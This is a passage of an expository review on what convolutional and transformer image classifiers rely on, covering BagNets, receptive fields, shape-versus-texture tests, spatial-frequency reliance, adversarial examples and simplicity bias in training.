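Local evidence can be shape or text as well as texture. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches that gave BagNets the most evidence for each class. BagNets recognised flamingos largely by their beaks and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, which are local shapes. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so BagNets confused them with T-shirts and websites. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNets'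 success supports the view that global shape is unnecessary for most of ImageNet, but it doesn't establish that texture alone is enough.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether standard networks add up evidence in the same way. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, hiding several distant patches together changes the score by the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone. Such a network would give five loose wheels a higher score for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because it ignores whether there is a frame between the wheels.

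Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced about a quarter of each image with patches of uniform colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. They then checked how closely the sum of the separate changes in a network's output matched the joint change. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network, parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted very little. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions, so they are less like BagNets, which score small patches separately and add up the results.

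VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent when images were turned into textures, which keep local patterns but break up the arrangement of the objects' parts. People found these images much harder to recognise. The comparison favours VGG-16, however, because the method generates textures by matching statistics of a network's hidden activations. The method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, so the result may not apply to them.

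Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's evidence maps to select 100 small squares to hide in each image, about 13 per cent of its area. Hiding the squares selected using the 17-pixel BagNet reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Masks chosen by four standard methods with access to the tested network's own weights usually did less damage. BagNets and ordinary networks therefore depend on many of the same parts. This doesn't establish that ordinary networks ignore how the parts are arranged, because a network that checks whether the ears are above the eyes would also fail if the ears were hidden.

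### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The pixels with a non-negligible influence on a unit form its effective receptive field, which is only part of the theoretical field determined by the filter sizes and strides. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* measures this influence by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{i,j}$, the rate at which the unit's output $y$ changes with pixel $(i,j)$.

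Central pixels have more influence because more paths connect them to the unit. For example, suppose each layer in a stack adds two neighbouring values, starting from a row of pixels. After one layer, the two pixels in the receptive field have influences of 1 and 1. After two layers, the influences are 1, 2, 1, because the middle pixel contributes to both values being added. After four layers, they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which already resembles a bell curve.

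For $n$ layers of filters $k$ pixels wide, with equal weights and a stride of 1, the standard deviation of this curve is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With twenty layers of 3-pixel filters, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, and the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. With eighty layers, the standard deviation is 7.3 pixels and the theoretical width is 161. Quadrupling the depth therefore almost quadruples the theoretical width but only doubles the effective width. Strides widen the effective field, while skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, narrow it.

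Training can also widen the effective field. The paper describes a ResNet that labelled each region of a street scene and had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. Another ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, but even after training its effective field did not fill the 32-pixel images.

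An effective receptive field of 150 pixels is much wider than the largest BagNet patch, so its limited size cannot by itself explain why a network would rely on small patches. A wide field also doesn't prove that a unit uses the arrangement of parts, because the unit may just add up the evidence in the field.

### Figurines, silhouettes and sawtooth edges

Psychologists have tested the use of global shape more directly by changing the images. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two networks trained on ImageNet, the 8-layer AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19, using the top-5 criterion.

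| Images | VGG-19 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of glass figurines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outline drawings | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

People recognise all these objects easily, but the networks may have failed on some of them because the images were unfamiliar, as may also be true of sketches. For example, "envelope" was among VGG-19's top five classes for 19 of the 40 outlines, probably because thin black lines on white resemble writing on an envelope. Colour also mattered. Only 7 silhouettes were classified correctly in white on black, and only 9 in red on white.

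In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled silhouettes with the texture of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's top five classes included the shape's class for 8 of 40 images and the texture's class for 7. Of the 8 shapes it identified, 7 were manufactured objects and one was an animal. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by members of the same group, describes the networks as having classified these images by texture. This overstates the original results, in which VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's for 23 images and a lower one for 17, and usually ranked both below several classes that matched neither.

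The silhouettes are the best evidence that these networks use shape at all, because a silhouette has no texture apart from its uniform colour. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had earlier concluded that sensitivity to shape emerges when networks learn from natural photographs. Baker and colleagues accepted that the networks use contours but suspected that they use only local ones. A hammer can be identified by its claw alone, whereas many animals have similar local contours and differ mainly in their proportions. This would explain why the networks did better on manufactured objects.

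To test this, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local contours. VGG-19 still ranked the correct class in its top five for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, its top five included "sweatshirt". People who saw the rearranged figures for one second identified only 28 per cent. The researchers then kept the overall form but gave the edges a sawtooth pattern. VGG-19 got none of the six right, while people identified 92 per cent.

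This reversal comes from only six images and one network. Rearranging the parts also had some effect on VGG-19, since the probability of the correct class was on average 2.26 times higher for intact silhouettes than for rearranged ones. The sawtooth edges may have added misleading evidence as well as removing useful contours, since the network often classified these figures as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. The experiment supports the claim that the network relies strongly on local contours, but it does not justify the paper's broader conclusion that networks trained for object recognition do not represent global shape at all.

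In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half of each and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankenstein" figures keep nearly all the local contours but have the wrong overall form. They confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*.

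In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out that the flip has no effect on a symmetrical shape and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. Any test that still counts the original label as correct has another problem, because a network might detect that the bottom half is the wrong way round and still output "bear" for lack of a better class.

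### The same patches arranged as two animals

Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem by using images whose correct label changes when their patches are rearranged. Each of these visual anagrams consists of 16 square patches that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another, such as an elephant, in a different one.

Doshi and colleagues made the anagrams with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step, guided by a text description. At every step, the program estimated the noise once for the first arrangement of the patches and once for the second. They put the second estimate back into the original order, added it to the first and used the total to update the image. Over many steps, this produced patches that formed one animal in the first arrangement and the other animal in the second.

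The resulting test has 72 pairs of images and nine animals. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both images correctly. A classifier that only added up evidence from the 16 patches would give both images the same answer, so it would always get at least one wrong. Random guessing would get both right in 1 pair in 81, or 1.2 per cent.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, many of them vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to pass information between any two patches, however far apart.

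| Model | Type and training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Convolutional, class labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Convolutional, class labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Convolutional, class labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, images without labels | 61.1% |
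| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, images with text | 77.8% |

The best models came close to human performance. ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right and the best BagNet got 4, so ResNet-50 seems to use relationships that small patches cannot capture, though not very often. Training on Stylized-ImageNet made little or no difference to the score.

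Rearranging the patches creates new contours where they meet, and a network might classify the image from these contours instead of the global arrangement. The low BagNet scores are evidence that small details at the joins are not enough, but they don't rule out larger local cues. Each patch is 64 pixels across, so a network could recognise a head formed by two or three neighbouring patches without using the form of the whole animal.

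Attention alone does not explain the high scores. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 are transformers of the same size with similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.4 and 75.0 per cent top-1, but their anagram scores differ by 54 points. The difference must come mostly from their training or from how Doshi and colleagues read out their answers. SigLIP learned from images paired with text and classified the anagrams by comparing them with written category names, while ViT-B/16 used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The comparison does not separate the effects of the training objective, the training images and the method of classification.

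The anagram score may also depend on a network's familiarity with the style. The anagrams are artificial paintings in black on a grey background, and a network that handles paintings badly will fail whether or not it uses arrangement. Across the 86 models, the score correlated with robustness to image noise (0.81). Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that sensitivity to arrangement goes along with other desirable properties, but the score may partly measure how well a model handles unusual images in general.

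Doshi and colleagues also restricted attention in DINOv2, one layer at a time. The anagram score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when patches could exchange information only with more distant ones. Restricting attention to nearby patches caused a smaller drop in ViT-B/16, which had a low score to begin with.

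In the other experiment, which included convolutional networks, Doshi and colleagues measured how similar each model's internal responses were for two images of different animals made from the same patches, and for two images of the same animal made from different patches. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared patches made the responses more similar, but by the later layers only the animal affected similarity. In ResNet-50, responses to images with the same patches remained more similar than responses to images of the same animal through the last layer.

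### Training when shape predicts the class

Baker and colleagues left open whether a convolutional network could learn global shape from more suitable training images. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* starts with simple images on which networks rely on colour and texture rather than shape, then removes those cues. The networks have to distinguish horizontal grey rectangles from vertical ones, or a grey L from a grey T. They learned to classify by shape, so their earlier reliance on colour and texture was a shortcut. Failure could have meant that the architecture was unable to use the relevant shapes.

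Telling an L from a T is a modest test of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. Both letters consist of the same two bars, but the corner of an L looks different from the junction of a T even within a small patch, so a network could pass by detecting these local shapes.

Being able to learn shape is also different from preferring it. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, suggest that people and convolutional networks may come to rely on shape for different reasons. People may do so because of constraints on how they perceive and learn, and networks because shape happened to predict the class in their training images. The researchers studied how both learn in a new environment. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the class better. They also tended to learn only one of several predictive features.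 This is evidence that their bias towards shape did not come from the new images. A network trained only on grey Ls and Ts gives no such evidence of a bias, because it had no colour or texture to learn instead.

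## Which spatial frequencies the networks use

Spatial frequency describes how rapidly brightness varies across an image. The gradual change from a pale cat to a dark sofa is low frequency, while the alternating light and dark hairs in its coat are high frequency. A network that depends on the hairs may fail when they are blurred, even if a person can still easily recognise the cat.

### An image as a sum of waves

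The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a row of $D$ pixels, the coefficient at frequency $d$ is

$$\hat{x}[d]=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{p=0}^{D-1}x[p]\,e^{-2\pi i pd/D}.$$

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the wave's strength (amplitude), and its angle gives the wave's position (phase). Adding the waves together recovers the original pixels exactly. In an image 224 pixels wide, the highest-frequency wave along a row has 112 cycles, alternating between light and dark at every pixel.

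Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency power. As Jo and Bengio (2017) note in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter.

Spatial frequency does not cleanly separate texture from shape. A wall of large bricks is a texture with strong low frequencies. A sharp outline contains both high and low frequencies, because a sudden step from dark to light requires waves of many frequencies whose phases line up.

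A convolutional network normally takes pixels as input rather than Fourier coefficients, and this choice affects its accuracy even though both contain the same information. In *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial* (2026), a 14-layer network lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy on 10 ImageNet classes when it received the coefficients instead, and about 30 points on 100 classes. This is probably because local filters are much less useful when neighbouring values are unrelated, as they are in images with shuffled pixels.

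### Frequency in the image and frequency in the function

Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first, a tendency called spectral bias. This bias concerns response frequency, the rate at which a network's output changes with its input. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes this from image frequency, the rate at which brightness changes between pixels. Spectral bias is therefore different from a preference for blurry images.

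Suppose a classifier measures only the average brightness of an image, which is the lowest image frequency, and divides the range into twenty narrow bands labelled alternately "cat" and "frog". Its output switches back and forth as the brightness increases. Another classifier computes a weighted sum that detects a fine checkerboard, the highest image frequency, and its output rises in a straight line as the checkerboard gets stronger. Spectral bias would favour the checkerboard classifier because its output varies more smoothly with its input.

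*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures a network's bias towards simple functions by how much of its sensitivity falls on the lowest quarter of image frequencies. This measure works only if simple functions of photographs are the ones that depend on coarse content. The checkerboard classifier is an exception, because it is simple but depends on fine detail.

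Image classifiers often learn coarse content first, but this may be because of the labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each CIFAR-10 image into a low-frequency part, made of the Fourier coefficients within a radius $r$ of zero frequency, and a high-frequency part made of the rest. They trained one ResNet-18 on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels.

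After one pass through the training set, the network trained with correct labels classified about 40 per cent of the low-frequency images correctly at $r=4$, which keeps only about 5 per cent of the coefficients. The network trained with shuffled labels learned almost nothing from these images. Both networks had the same architecture and the same photographs, so the early preference for coarse content depends on the labels too. The researchers suggest that coarse content is more reliably related to the labels people assign, so learning it reduces the loss fastest.

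Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested the role of the data more directly. They made four sets of artificial images, each with four classes. In each set, one class contained waves from only one frequency band, and this band differed between sets. A ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four sets, even when its band was the highest. It learned whichever frequencies best separated the classes.

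The same happened with photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures have less power than the other classes at almost every frequency. The network learned both classes faster than the rest.

### A theorem for linear convolutional networks

The order of learning does not determine which solution a network ends up with. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derives that solution for networks without nonlinearities. Such a network computes a single weighted sum of its input, $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, and labels the input by the sum's sign. Fully connected and convolutional versions can both produce any weights $\beta$, and differ only in which weights gradient descent finds.

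The theorem applies when some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly. The loss then keeps shrinking as the weights grow, so the theorem describes the direction in which $\beta$ grows. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that training drives the loss to zero and that this direction converges. For a fully connected network of any depth, the limit is the direction of the $\beta$ with the smallest L2 norm, $\|\beta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_p\beta[p]^2}$, that satisfies $y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge 1$ for every training example $x_n$ with label $y_n=\pm1$.

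The convolutional network has $L$ layers, of which all but the last are convolutions with filters as wide as the input. Under the same constraints, gradient descent favours a small value of

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

called the bridge penalty, where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$.

The exponent comes from the way the layers combine. Convolution becomes multiplication in the Fourier domain, so each Fourier coefficient of $\beta$ is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For $L$ factors whose product has size $b$, the sum of squares is smallest when each factor has size $b^{1/L}$, which gives $Lb^{2/L}$. With two layers, this sum is 2 for one coefficient of size 1 and a total of 4 for four coefficients of size 1/2.

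For a two-layer network, the penalty is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients (the L1 norm), and an example with four pixels is enough to show its effect.

| Weights on the pixels, $\beta$ | L2 norm | Sizes of the Fourier coefficients | Fourier L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

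The fully connected penalty is the same for all three predictors. The convolutional penalty is twice as high for the single-pixel predictor as for the other two, because its strength is spread over all four frequencies. This ratio grows with depth, to 4 with three layers and 8 with four. The predictor in the last row alternates as fast as possible but has the same penalty as the uniform average, so the theorem predicts a preference for using few frequencies, whether they are high or low.

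For networks with more than two layers, the proof shows only that training approaches a stationary point of the penalty problem, which may not be the best solution. Gunasekar and colleagues expect real networks, with their rectifiers, pooling and many parallel filters, to have a related but different bias. They leave open what happens with small filters.

### Why small filters respond to a broad range of frequencies

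The predictor (1, 0, 0, 0) uses one pixel and responds equally to every frequency, while the uniform average responds to only one frequency but uses the whole row. Both illustrate the Fourier uncertainty principle, which is that a filter confined to a few neighbouring pixels must respond to a wide range of frequencies. A filter 3 pixels wide therefore can't respond only to the slowest waves in a 224-pixel row.

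Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, argue that this helps explain adversarial examples. These are images with a small change, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. The changes often contain a lot of high-frequency energy.

Caro and colleagues trained networks with small shared filters, full-width shared filters and small unshared filters (locally connected layers). On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN, adversarial changes had the highest frequencies for the networks with small shared filters. This pattern did not hold on MNIST or a similar set of clothing images, which they attribute to a lack of useful fine detail. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share of the adversarial changes' energy fell as the filters widened from 3 to 32 pixels.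 The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

In another experiment, they gave every CIFAR-10 training and test image a faint pattern that revealed its class. They placed the pattern at low, medium or high frequencies and measured how well linear networks could use it.

| Linear network | Layers | No pattern | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width filters | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
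| Full-width filters | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small shared filters | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small shared filters | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

Results can be compared within a column, where every network received an equally strong pattern, but not across columns, because the researchers made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times fainter than the low-frequency one to allow for the weaker high frequencies in photographs. The three-layer network with small shared filters used the fine patterns almost perfectly, while the one with full-width filters hardly used them. Locality and weight sharing together make fine detail easier to learn, and depth strengthens the effect. Pooling makes fine detail harder to learn, so which frequencies a complete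 network favours depends on all of these.

Among models trained on ImageNet, adversarial changes also had higher frequencies for purely convolutional networks than for vision transformers. This comparison is weaker evidence about filter size, because transformers differ in other ways too. According to earlier work cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026), attention itself weakens high frequencies from layer to layer.

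### What happens when frequencies are removed

A network may use fine detail without needing it. Jo and Bengio tested this by training networks on normal and filtered CIFAR-10 images. Their low-pass filter kept the lowest frequencies, about 37 per cent of the coefficients. Their random filter deleted each coefficient with a probability of 10 per cent and used the same deletions for every image. They chose filters that left the objects recognisable, but judged this by eye without testing it on volunteers. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer ResNet.

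| Training images | Normal test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on low-pass images made only slightly more errors on normal photographs than the network trained on normal photographs, so coarse content is nearly sufficient for this task. But the network trained on normal photographs still came to depend on fine detail, as its error rate more than quadrupled when that detail was removed.

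Jo and Bengio's conclusion from these results, that networks learn surface statistics instead of high-level concepts, is too strong, because some of the errors may come from unfamiliar artefacts and not from the loss of a cue. The filters leave visible artefacts, and the random filter doubled the error rate although it removed only a tenth of the coefficients from across the whole spectrum. Training on all three kinds of image removed most of the gap, which Jo and Bengio attribute to familiarity with these particular filters. Depth had little effect, as the largest gap for the network trained on normal images was 20.2 points with 92 layers and 18.2 with 200.

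### Frequency shortcuts

A network can also rely on a small set of frequencies to recognise one class. To find such sets, Shunxin Wang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They kept the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, then tested the network on images of all ten classes with every other frequency filtered out. If the network still recognised the class but also assigned many images from other classes to it, they called the set a frequency shortcut.

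A ResNet-18 recognised 80 per cent of the filtered zebras and mislabelled 12 per cent of the other filtered images as zebras. For container ships the figures were 54 and 19 per cent. When the researchers added images with replaced textures to the training data, the zebra shortcut disappeared but one for Siamese cats appeared. The network then recognised 98 per cent of the filtered Siamese cats, but it also labelled 55 per cent of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. This may have become its default label for filtered images, so the zebra result is better evidence of a shortcut.

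The researchers then tested the networks on drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of related objects, counting "zebra" as the correct answer for a horse. ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 2 of 70 horses, compared with an average of 37 per cent correct across the ten classes. This suggests that a horse's shape without stripes is not enough for the network to answer "zebra". However, stripes are a good way to tell a zebra from a horse, so not labelling a horse "zebra" is hardly a mistake.

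Small datasets could exaggerate the problem, since a few frequencies are more likely to separate ten classes than a thousand. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a faster search and found frequency shortcuts on the full ImageNet in both convolutional networks and transformers. Most of these shortcuts matched textures. They could help on unfamiliar test sets that preserved texture but hurt performance on artistic renditions. A good score on new photographs may therefore partly reflect the same shortcuts.

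### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Suppose a faint, fine pattern appears in most cat photographs and few frog photographs. A network that uses it will do better on new photographs, so the pattern is a real cue rather than a coincidence memorised from the training photographs. But someone could reverse the pattern by changing each pixel slightly. The network would then classify the picture as a frog, although it still looks like the same cat.

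Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019) that a network can be vulnerable to tiny changes in an image because it has learned something true about the data that people do not perceive. High accuracy and this vulnerability would then have the same cause.

Haohan Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images that fit this account. A ResNet-18 classified each image correctly from its high-frequency part, which people can barely make out, and incorrectly from its low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. They picked these images as illustrations, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

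Their other results are less favourable. They trained networks on only one part of each image and tested them on complete images, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Radius $r$ | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks trained on high frequencies fitted at least 94 per cent of their training images, but most did little better than guessing when tested on complete images. Complete images contain strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images, so the poor results may not mean that invisible detail predicts the label poorly. Testing the networks on high-frequency images would give a better estimate of how much the fine detail predicts.

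Even if some invisible patterns predict the label, adversarial changes may not use them. They could also exploit quirks of a network that are unrelated to any class. Caro and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images had adversarial changes at different frequencies, which suggests that the architecture plays a role. This is evidence against explaining adversarial examples by the data alone, but the data could still contain many predictive patterns, with the architecture affecting which ones a network learns.

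High frequencies account for only part of the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and smoothing the filters alone provides little protection. Haohan Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight the sum of its neighbours, which makes the filters less sensitive to fine detail. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 3 per cent of its range, this raised accuracy only from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, and it lowered accuracy on normal images from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by such attacks, reached 40.3 per cent under attack and 70.7 per cent on normal images.

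### The frequencies people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues compared 14 people with 76 networks by hiding different spatial frequencies under noise. The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to low-contrast greyscale, then added noise confined to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The people and the networks sorted the images into 16 classes, such as bear, boat and chair.

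For each band, the researchers measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. If a little noise was enough, they concluded that the band was important for recognition. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and called its width the bandwidth of the observer's "channel".

The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, and people were typically most sensitive to noise at 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies both above and below the human channel therefore disrupted the networks but not the people, so the networks were more sensitive to noise in coarse patterns as well as in fine detail.

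Networks with narrower channels were also more likely to classify images by shape when the images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Subramanian and colleagues define shape bias as the share of all these images that a network classifies by shape, whereas other studies leave out images that it classifies by neither cue. Bandwidth accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks, or 51 per cent when combined with centre frequency and peak sensitivity.

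This correlation doesn't establish that a narrow channel causes a network to use shape. The networks with the strongest shape bias included transformers and large convolutional networks, and their architecture or training could have affected both channel width and shape bias. Noise may also disrupt a network at frequencies it doesn't use for recognition, by activating filters that would otherwise be inactive. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that in people, adding noise to a frequency band gives different results from removing the band.

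A better test would change the frequencies a network can use during training. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a way to do this for the human channel, the band of frequencies that people use. The method replaces 30 or 50 per cent of the training images with versions that randomise the phases of the waves outside this channel but keep their amplitudes. These versions have the same overall balance of frequencies as the originals, but preserve the object's structure only within the channel.

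## How training chooses between cues that both predict the label

Using both fur and outline to recognise cats would be safer than using only one, because a cat with unusual fur would still have the right outline. But networks often learn one cue well and neglect the other. The formula for the gradient partly explains why.

### How one cue uses up the gradient

Take two classes, $y=1$ for cats and $y=-1$ for frogs, and a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a fur cue and an outline cue, $z=w_f x_f+w_o x_o$. The probability it gives the correct label is $p=1/(1+e^{-yz})$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for either weight is

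$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=-(1-p)\,y\,x_i .$$

The gradients for the fur weight and the outline weight both contain the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the classifier is guessing between two classes and 0.01 when $p$ reaches 0.99. Once the classifier is confident because of the fur, the weight on the outline almost stops changing too, however useful the outline might be.

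Suppose both cues always match the label but the fur signal is three times as strong, so $x_f=3y$ and $x_o=y$. If both weights start at zero, $w_f$ is always three times $w_o$. Since $x_f$ is also three times as large as $x_o$, the fur contributes nine times as much to the score. When the predicted probability of "cat" reaches $p=0.99$, the score for a cat is 4.6, of which 4.14 comes from the fur and 0.46 from the outline. Removing the fur then lowers the probability to 0.61, although training on the outline alone would eventually have brought it to 0.99.

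A network can also favour one cue over another because the other is rarer. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) considers one cue that appears in every example of a class and another that appears in only some. Neither appears in the other class, so either one identifies the class. The network still learns the rarer cue more slowly, and it does not reach high confidence on examples that have only that cue. The paper calls this gradient starvation.

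A small change in the data can make a network ignore a cue it would otherwise use. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift of the points made a straight line sufficient, the network used only horizontal position.

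Squared error has the same effect as cross-entropy. Its gradient is proportional to the remaining error, $y-z$, so it shrinks once one cue brings the score close to its target.

### Cues that a network can read before training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) asked whether researchers can tell in advance which cue a network will favour. They made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and controlled how well each property predicted the label. To find out what a network represents, they froze its weights and trained a single linear layer to name the shape, texture or colour from its internal activations. This layer's accuracy measures how linearly decodable the property is.

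Colour, shape and texture could all be decoded well above chance from networks with random weights, colour most easily and texture least. When AlexNet and ResNet-50 were then trained on images in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, they always favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training: colour over shape, and shape over texture. The other property sometimes became less decodable than it had been in the untrained network, even though it also predicted every label.

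Shape beat texture here, so convolutional networks do not favour texture in every set of images. But a linear layer can decode information that the network's own answer doesn't depend on, so decoding a cue doesn't show that the network uses it.

Another of their experiments did measure which cues a network used. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list held an easy cue that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half held a hard cue based on exclusive-or. For two inputs, exclusive-or is true when exactly one of them is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the answer, so no weighted sum can compute it.

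Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy cue matched the label, while the hard cue matched it 90 per cent of the time. To test the network's use of each cue, they made the other cue unpredictive. The network used the hard cue when the easy one was barely predictive, but it relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. An easy cue can therefore suppress the network's use of a harder one that predicts the label better.

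### Simplicity bias

The preference for easy cues is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of zero and all the negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate along the line in five slabs.

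The main artificial dataset used by Shah and colleagues has 50 cues, each of which predicts the label perfectly. One cue is simple and the other 49 are complex, five-slab cues. To measure how much the networks relied on a cue, the researchers shuffled its values between examples, which breaks its link with the label. The networks could no longer tell the classes apart when the simple cue was shuffled, but they still separated them perfectly when all 49 complex cues were shuffled at once. They had learned nothing useful from the complex cues, although a rule that combined those cues with the simple one would have tolerated larger disturbances to the input.

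Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. The researchers found this extreme bias toward one cue in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

They also made the simple cue uninformative for 10 per cent of the examples, so a network using only that cue could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy, while one using the slabs could still reach 100 per cent. Networks still relied on the simple cue alone, so the bias lowered their accuracy even on new data of the same kind. Adversarial training and averaging several networks did not reliably fix the problem.

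These datasets have an unusually wide gap between easy and hard cues, so the results don't show that a network ignores every harder cue in a photograph. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* found on similar collages that the choice of nonlinearity can also change which half a network learns. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias for networks with a single hidden layer, so it requires neither depth nor convolution.

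### Separating predictivity from availability

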